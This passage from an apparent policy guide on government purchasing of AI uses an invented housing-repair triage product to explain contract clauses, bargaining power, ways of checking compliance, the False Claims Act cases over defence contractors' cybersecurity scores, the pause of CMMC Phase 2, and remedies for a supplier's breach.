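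If the software firm uses an open-weight model, it can keep exactly the version that passed the agency's test, and nobody can withdraw or alter that version without the firm's knowledge. But nobody has promised to tell the firm about newly discovered flaws, repair them or explain how the model was trained. The agency should therefore treat the firm as if it were the developer. The contract could require the firm to name the version it uses, keep a copy, watch for published flaws and fix them by a set date. If the firm is too small to do this, it can pay another company to host and support the model, and that company can sign the flow-down terms.

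### What gives a buyer bargaining power

GSA negotiates on behalf of one of the world's largest customers, yet it gave up the broad licence, the ban on foreign components and most of the neutrality rules. Suppliers could credibly threaten to stay away. According to Will, some were warning that they might have to pursue government work outside GSA. GSA kept the data terms largely intact, perhaps because many AI suppliers already make similar promises to their business customers.

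The housing agency may have some influence over the software firm, but it has very little over the model developer, which probably has thousands of customers like the software firm. The agency's contract can require the software firm to pass duties on to the developer, but the firm may lack the bargaining power to get the developer to accept them.

A buyer's bargaining power depends as much on its alternatives as on the size of its purchase. An agency can reject bad terms if it still has the staff to sort repair requests by hand for another year. If four products can do the job, the agency can make its most important terms a condition of bidding. A buyer that can still leave after the contract starts has a better chance of getting faults fixed. GSA's clause protects that option by requiring suppliers to export the government's data in open or standard formats and to avoid restrictions that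 would materially impair a move to a competitor.

Standard commercial terms cost a supplier little because its lawyers write them once for all customers. Different terms require more legal work and perhaps a separate version of the product. Palantir told GSA that the agency's clause was "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices in the commercial market".

GSA's clause overrides the supplier's terms, but only between the parties who signed the contract. If the agency's contract forbids anyone to store its data for more than a day and the developer's terms allow 30 days, the software firm can't use that contract to make the developer delete the data sooner, because the developer never signed it. The firm has to negotiate with the developer, switch to another one or breach its contract with the agency.

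**Joint purchasing** helps small buyers most, provided that they ask for the same thing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software firm would have to spend $60,000 to set up the testing an agency wants, and expects $40,000 in profit from each agency before that cost. It would refuse one agency. If five agencies asked for identical testing, it would earn $200,000 and pay the $60,000 once, so it would accept. But if each of the five wanted its own version, the testing would cost $300,000 and the firm would refuse them all. An agency may therefore achieve more with a mediocre clause that every housing agency uses than with an excellent one that it alone uses.

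GSA's shared catalogue shows that buyers can purchase together without asking for much on safety. In August 2025 GSA added products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that this gave federal, state and local governments cheaper access. GSA did not plan to add its AI clause to the catalogue until 15 months later, which meant adding it to existing contracts as well as new ones. It would have been simpler to ask for the terms before admitting the companies.

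### When the buyer removes the supplier's safety terms

Buyers' power over suppliers can also work against safety. Early in 2026 the US defence department clashed with Anthropic over the company's refusal to support certain surveillance and weapons uses. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that Anthropic faced an ultimatum to accept use for "all lawful purposes", and that an order to stop using its products followed.

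Serious arguments support the department's position. Legislators and courts decide what the armed forces may do, and they answer to the public in a way that a software company does not. A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that the supplier won't object halfway through a lawful operation.

The case for Anthropic's position is that a use can be legal and still be a bad idea, particularly if the law was written before the technology existed. A developer may know that its model is too unreliable for some tasks. It is also normal for sellers to decline certain work and for buyers to go elsewhere. The department went well beyond that when it labelled the company a supply chain risk, because other suppliers could see what they might lose by refusing.

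GSA's March draft, released soon after the break with Anthropic, would have extended the department's position to civilian contracts. It granted the licence for any lawful purpose and stated that an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or change its weights, so refusals trained into the model could have stayed, but suppliers might have had to remove a separate filter that blocked certain requests. A supplier with enough bargaining power could have got the buyer to agree to different terms for an individual order.

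Yet the same draft required suppliers to warn the government within seven days if they weakened a model's safeguards. GSA evidently wanted safeguards against a model's mistakes but not supplier limits on how the government could use it, although in practice the same safeguard can both prevent mistakes and limit use.

GSA dropped the "any lawful Government purpose" licence in June, but its final clause still takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service. A supplier that wants to keep a limit on use should therefore get the buyer to agree to it in the contract.

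The housing agency could remove a useful safeguard by accident if its contract overrides all supplier policies. Suppose the model developer's usage policy requires a person to review decisions that affect someone's housing. A manager trying to save money could stop the review, and the software firm would have no contractual ground to object, although the developer could still end the firm's access to its model for breaking the policy. To avoid this, the agency should read both companies' usage policies before it signs, and list in the contract the restrictions that will stay in force.

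## Checking compliance and acting on a breach

The housing agency's contract now sets a pass mark for RepairRank and lets the agency stop paying if the software fails. These terms protect tenants only if somebody runs the test, reads the result and is willing to act on it. Buyers can neglect this work, as happened in US defence contracting, where for years contractors reported their own compliance with a cyber security standard and officials had no routine way of checking.

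### Six ways to check a supplier

| Check | What it can detect | Cost | How a supplier can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-attestation** | Failures that the supplier knows about and admits | Almost nothing for the buyer | Give itself the benefit of every doubt, or leave an old statement uncorrected |
| **Document review** | Missing tests, and records that contradict each other | A few days of skilled staff time | Send only flattering documents, or write them just before the review |
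| **Certification** | Weaknesses in how the firm manages its AI work | The supplier pays, and usually passes the cost on | Leave the weakest team outside the certificate's scope |
| **The buyer's own tests** | Errors on the buyer's own cases | Staff time to prepare new cases | Submit a specially tuned version |
| **An audit under the contract** | Practices that differ from the paperwork | Staff or hired auditors, and the supplier's time | Tidy up during the notice period |
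| **An outside assessor** | Much the same as an audit, but with more expertise | Often the highest of the six | Pick a lenient assessor, narrow the scope or keep the report from the buyer |

For RepairRank, the agency's own test is the best value because it measures the error that could kill someone. But the test would not show whether the firm was storing tenants' messages on an insecure server, so the agency also needs to see records. A signed statement from the firm is also worth having, mainly because the firm can face legal consequences if it is false.

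The Australian contract template gives buyers good access to records. The seller has 10 business days to provide any report the buyer asks for, and must include evidence that it is accurate. With reasonable notice, the buyer, or anyone it authorises in writing, can also visit the seller's premises and copy relevant material, including details of the seller's compliance with international standards. An optional clause lists AI records that the seller must hand over on request, such as risk assessments and documents on reliability and safety.

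The Digital Transformation Agency has each side pay its own audit costs, unless the seller has materially overcharged, in which case the seller must pay the buyer's auditor. A seller that has skipped its safety tests only has to fix the problem promptly. The agency should extend the exception to serious safety failures, because a small buyer may otherwise decide it can't afford an audit.

Another optional clause requires a cloud service to match the seller's public statements about it, such as those on a website. If the software firm advertises that it tests every release, a buyer that keeps this clause can treat that claim as a contractual promise.

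### What happened when defence contractors vouched for themselves

NIST SP 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' networks. They cover areas such as passwords, monitoring user activity and fixing known flaws. Since October 2016, the US defence department has had to include in all its contracts a clause that makes the list binding on contractors holding such information. These contractors must meet every requirement or have a plan to do so.

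The Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledges that the US Department of Defense had relied on bidders' own representations of compliance, with government assessments "in some instances".

The department's inspector general published five audit reports between 2018 and 2023, covering 29 contractors. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), the audits found weaknesses in basic protections. Four of the five found contractors that did not enforce strong passwords or a second proof of identity, and four found contractors that were slow to identify or fix flaws in their networks. All five found that contracting officials had not set up a process to verify that contractors met the requirements the auditors selected.

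These results count audits, not firms, so they don't show what share of all defence contractors fell short. The DoD Office of Inspector General also didn't choose its sample for the 2019 audit statistically. But Cybersecurity Ventures reports that none of the companies assessed by a security firm met the whole standard, although all of them knew about the clause and wanted to comply. The same article cites an industry survey in which fewer than 60% of respondents had read the clause. A firm that sells security services has an interest in finding problems, but companies that hadn't read the clause were unlikely to comply with it.

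From late 2020 the US Department of Defense (DoD) asked contractors to score themselves. Full compliance earns 110 points, and a contractor that has done very little can score as low as −203. *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2021), the clause in the Code of Federal Regulations, assigns these results a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generates its own score. The rule left out existing contracts, and the DoD Office of Inspector General warned in 2022 that weaknesses at contractors holding them could therefore go undetected.

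Self-reported scores have since risen, from an average of 33 in 2025 to 51 in 2026, according to a survey described in Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). Over the same period, contractors' confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell significantly. CyberSheath, which has an interest in the results, commissioned the survey. Even if the figures are right, the average is still well short of 110, and it's unclear from the scores alone whether contractors improved their security or marked themselves more generously.

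### How the False Claims Act punishes a false score

The main deterrent to a false score is the False Claims Act, which makes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money liable to the government. A court can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of up to $27,018 per claim in 2023. Private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. This matters because an employee often knows about a false statement long before the buyer does.

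MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025), the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures. MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena.

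The company settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million and admitted these facts, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*. The whistleblower who brought the lawsuit received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. Foley & Lardner point out that the settlement mentions no theft of data. The government could act without waiting for harm because it had paid for security it did not get.

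The consultant's assessment was apparently accurate, but it went to MORSECORP, not the defence department. A buyer that requires an outside assessment should have the assessor send the report directly to the buyer.

A larger case followed in November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which make defence and space equipment, agreed to pay $13 million. *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the case. ILC's former director of security alleged that the company had not acted on concerns he raised internally. He will receive $2.35 million. The government alleged that consultants had told ILC about dozens of missing controls, and that its scores would have been −59 and 21 if it had prepared the plans needed to calculate them. It also alleged that ILC had been ineligible for defence contracts because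 ILC Astrospace had posted no assessment at all. If so, an official could have discovered the problem by checking whether a score had been posted.

ILC did not admit liability, and its parent company said it had resolved the issues before the settlement (Starks, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*, 2026). Two months earlier, Honeywell Aerospace had agreed to pay $2,042,518 over similar allegations (Justice Department, *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims*, 2026).

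Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements since the government began pursuing cyber security fraud in 2021. Whistleblowers started 11 of the cases, and ten of the 17 concerned NIST SP 800-171. Settlements are few for an industry with tens of thousands of suppliers, so a contractor that exaggerates its score faces a small chance of a large loss.

The Act could also apply to an AI supplier that knowingly sent false test results to a federal agency. But the defence cases were relatively easy to build because the standard has 110 definite requirements and a numerical score. NIST's AI framework has neither, so a prosecutor could more easily prove that a test report was false than that a supplier had not followed the framework. For example, a report might claim 196 correct answers when the log showed 186.

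The False Claims Act treats deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. This makes it harder for suppliers to avoid liability by not measuring their compliance. Otherwise, MORSECORP's experience might discourage them from hiring consultants who could find that their claims are false.

### The suspended move to outside assessors

The defence department responded to unreliable self-assessment with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels based on how sensitive a contractor's information is. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have extended checks by accredited outside assessors to contractors that hold sensitive information.

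On 13 July the department suspended Phase 2. Contracting officers were then instructed on 3 September to remove requirements for outside assessment from tenders and existing contracts. In late October a task force set out short- and medium-term steps for reform, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). But the suspension was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

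Contractors still have to meet NIST SP 800-171. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), the Pentagon will enforce it through self-assessments and selected government checks. The department has largely returned to the method its inspector general had criticised.

Cost was the department's main reason for pausing CMMC Phase 2. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More Work* gives official estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reports that high costs and long waits for audits were making some suppliers reconsider defence work.

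Most of the expense probably doesn't come from the outside assessor, though, because the two estimates differ by about $205,000, roughly a third of the larger one. A company that assesses itself honestly still has to buy the equipment, write the plans and train its staff. Some of the saving from self-assessment may come from companies that skip this work and claim to have done it.

There were also too few assessors. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained and Why Thousands of Small Business Owners Just* (2026) reports about 100 for more than 120,000 small contractors. At a hypothetical rate of one assessment per assessor per week, the first round would take more than 20 years. Anyone planning compulsory audits of AI suppliers would have to solve this problem first, because people who can assess AI products are probably scarcer than cybersecurity assessors.

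The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made the more basic objection that "compliance doesn't equal security." An assessment describes a company's defences at one moment, and the company can let them slip the following week. This limitation applies at least as strongly to self-assessment.

Outside assessments seem to find problems. In an industry survey that MeriTalk describes, 63% of contractors assessed by an outside body said they had passed at the first attempt. More than a third had not, even though nearly all had paid an adviser to help them prepare. These figures don't show whether certified contractors suffer fewer data thefts, which is what the department ultimately cares about.

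Lyndon Lattie's five-person company received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for an assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. To cut costs without lowering the standard, he proposed that the government mark sensitive information more carefully, so that fewer companies would need an assessment. An AI buyer could similarly require outside assessment only for products that can hurt people.

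Many contractors have kept pursuing CMMC certification despite the pause. In a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a firm that carries out CMMC assessments, 78.2% said they were still working towards certification or already had it. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that only 10.6% of subcontractors said their main contractor had paused its requirements. Redspin's customers may be keener on certification than most contractors, but the results suggest that a requirement can survive in private contracts after the government pauses it.

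### Assessors inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

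OpenAI's version, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has agreed with OpenAI what it will examine. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay.

An assessor with this kind of access might see an unfavourable test result that the company would never have published, or notice that the company had cut testing short to meet a launch date. Outsiders who scored companies on the White House commitments could do neither. The arrangements also implement part of the September 2026 accord, which called for independent evaluators, but the timing alone doesn't show that the accord caused them.

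The companies keep considerable control. If OpenAI and an assessor leave a subject out of the agreed scope, the public may never learn about problems there. A delay can also make a report much less useful, since a warning about a model helps most before its release. Anthropic compares METR's staff with the examiners that regulators station inside banks, but those examiners report to an authority that can punish the bank. METR can publish its findings but depends on others to act on them.

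A housing agency would benefit only indirectly. It might learn from a published report that the model underneath RepairRank is prone to some kind of error, but it is not the assessors' job to check the software firm or its product.

### Remedies, from a notice to exclusion

If a check reveals a breach, the agency should first send a written notice that names the clause, describes the failure and sets a date for correcting it. Under the Australian template, the start of a deadline depends on how and when the agency gives notice, because a phone call doesn't count and an email that arrives after 5 pm takes effect the next business day.

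The template then requires the seller to explain in a cure plan how it will fix a performance issue, and to carry out the plan. A useful plan identifies the cause and ends with a test, so a plan that says only "We will improve the model" is inadequate. The agency should also state in writing that it keeps its other rights when it accepts the plan, or the seller may argue that the agency agreed to wait.

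Service credits are quick to use because the parties agree the price reductions in advance and the buyer doesn't have to prove a loss. But the supplier may find it cheaper to give the credits than to fix the fault, as with the refund in the agency's first draft of its testing clause. A buyer should therefore reject any wording that makes credits its only remedy.

Withholding payment puts more pressure on the supplier, because the supplier then has to decide whether to sue. The template includes a right to defer payment. A buyer that withholds money without such a right may itself be in breach, and the supplier might respond by switching off the service.

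To get damages, the buyer has to show what the breach cost it. The template's indemnity, a promise to compensate for certain losses, covers the buyer's own costs and its liability to others, but not damage to reputation. The buyer recovers less if it was partly at fault. The parties can also use an optional clause on liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance, so the buyer doesn't have to prove its actual loss.

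The template lets the buyer terminate for fault, or for convenience without proving a breach. Termination for fault usually leaves the buyer better off financially, but it is riskier because a buyer that terminates without sufficient grounds can owe damages.

The last step is to keep the supplier out of later tenders. A seller that signs the Australian template warrants that it has had no "significant default" in any agreement with any agency, and it must disclose a breach of that warranty. The next buyer may therefore learn about an earlier termination. But the warranty is another self-attestation, and the firm may decide that its default was not significant, so a careful buyer would also check with the firm's previous customers.

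### One breach from start to finish

In this invented example, the agency signed a two-year contract for RepairRank on 1 February 2027, at $50,000 a quarter. As in the clause drafted earlier, the software must put at least 196 of 200 urgent requests in the same-day queue. The contract also gives the agency a $1,000 credit for each week a test is late.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect on money |
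|---|---|---|
| 2 August | A quarterly test is due. The firm says a new version is coming and does not take part | The fee continues |
| 4 August | The agency sends a notice requiring a test by 16 August | None yet |
| 16 August | RepairRank finds 186 urgent requests. Staff start sorting every request by hand | A $2,000 credit for the late test, and $6,000 a week in staff costs |
| 23 August | The repeat test, on new requests, finds 188 | The fee stops |
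| 30 August | The firm delivers a cure plan: replace the underlying model and test again by 20 September | None |
| 20 September | The new version finds 193, and the 20-business-day deadline expires | None |
| 21 September | The agency ends the contract for fault | The agency reserves its claim for damages |
| 1 November | The runner-up from the original tender takes over | $40,000 for setting up, then $70,000 a quarter |

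The late test mattered because, if the agency receives 20 urgent requests a week and RepairRank misses 7% of them, about three emergencies went into the wrong queue between 2 and 16 August. The firm's request to wait for the new version probably sounded reasonable.

The hardest decision comes on 20 September, when the software scores 193, three requests short of the pass mark but clearly better than before. A manager might sensibly allow another two weeks, in writing and with staff still checking by hand. But a second extension would then be harder to refuse, and the firm would learn that the pass mark was negotiable.

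The agency's claim includes $66,000 for 11 weeks of sorting by hand and $40,000 for setting up the replacement. The new supplier also charges $20,000 more in each of the five remaining quarters, which adds $100,000. The agency must subtract the RepairRank fee it did not pay for ten weeks, about $38,500, from the $206,000 total. That leaves about $167,500.

### Why buyers often do not enforce

Dependence on the system is probably the main reason. The agency in the example could stop using RepairRank because its staff still knew how to sort requests. If they had left after the software arrived, the agency would have had to choose between unsafe software and no system. An agency should keep enough trained people to run the service by hand for a few weeks, even though this reduces the saving that justified buying the software.

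Switching also costs money immediately, while the benefits come later and are uncertain. The agency has to find another supplier, move its data and retrain staff, none of which it has budgeted for that year. The official who recommended RepairRank may not want to explain why it has to be replaced.

A lawsuit may not be worth bringing either. Suppose the agency has a 70% chance of winning its $167,500, and legal fees would be $90,000 whatever happens:

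0.7 × $167,500 − $90,000 = $27,250

That is a small reward for a year of litigation, even before a negotiator for the firm offers $80,000 to settle. If the contract had capped the firm's liability at $100,000, the expected result would be a loss of $20,000, and the firm would know it. (A court may order the losing side to pay some of the winner's fees, which would change these sums.)

The Australian template sets a higher cap of three times the total price, or $1.2 million for this contract, unless the parties agree otherwise. The cap doesn't apply to personal injury, damage to property or breaches of privacy. Suppliers may bargain for a lower cap, and a buyer that agrees to one gives up much of the value of its other terms.

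Loss is also hard to prove when a mistake causes no serious harm. If RepairRank misses an emergency but a plumber happens to visit that afternoon, the agency loses no money, although the software was just as dangerous. If a tenant is hurt, the firm may blame the tenant's wording, the agency's settings or the employee who could have overruled the ranking. The agency can avoid some of these arguments by tying its remedies to the test result, as the RepairRank clause does, because it then doesn't have to show what any one mistake caused.

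There appears to be no public case of a buyer penalising an AI supplier for breaching a safety term in a contract. Disputes may have ended in confidential settlements, and many contracts with specific AI terms are very new. Buyers may also not be checking whether suppliers comply. In Australia, only about a fifth of organisations had assessed a vendor's claims even before buying. In the best-known clash between a government buyer and an AI supplier, the US defence department instead punished Anthropic for refusing to drop restrictions on use.

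Tenants have the most at stake but little power to enforce the contract. They did not sign it, so they generally can't sue the firm for breach, and any credit or withheld fee goes to the agency. An injured tenant might bring a negligence claim, but would first need to discover that software had ranked the request and that the software had failed its test. The agency could publish each quarter's results and tell tenants how to challenge a ranking. Where the law allows, it could also give tenants the right to enforce particular promises in the contract, although the firm would probably charge more for the risk.
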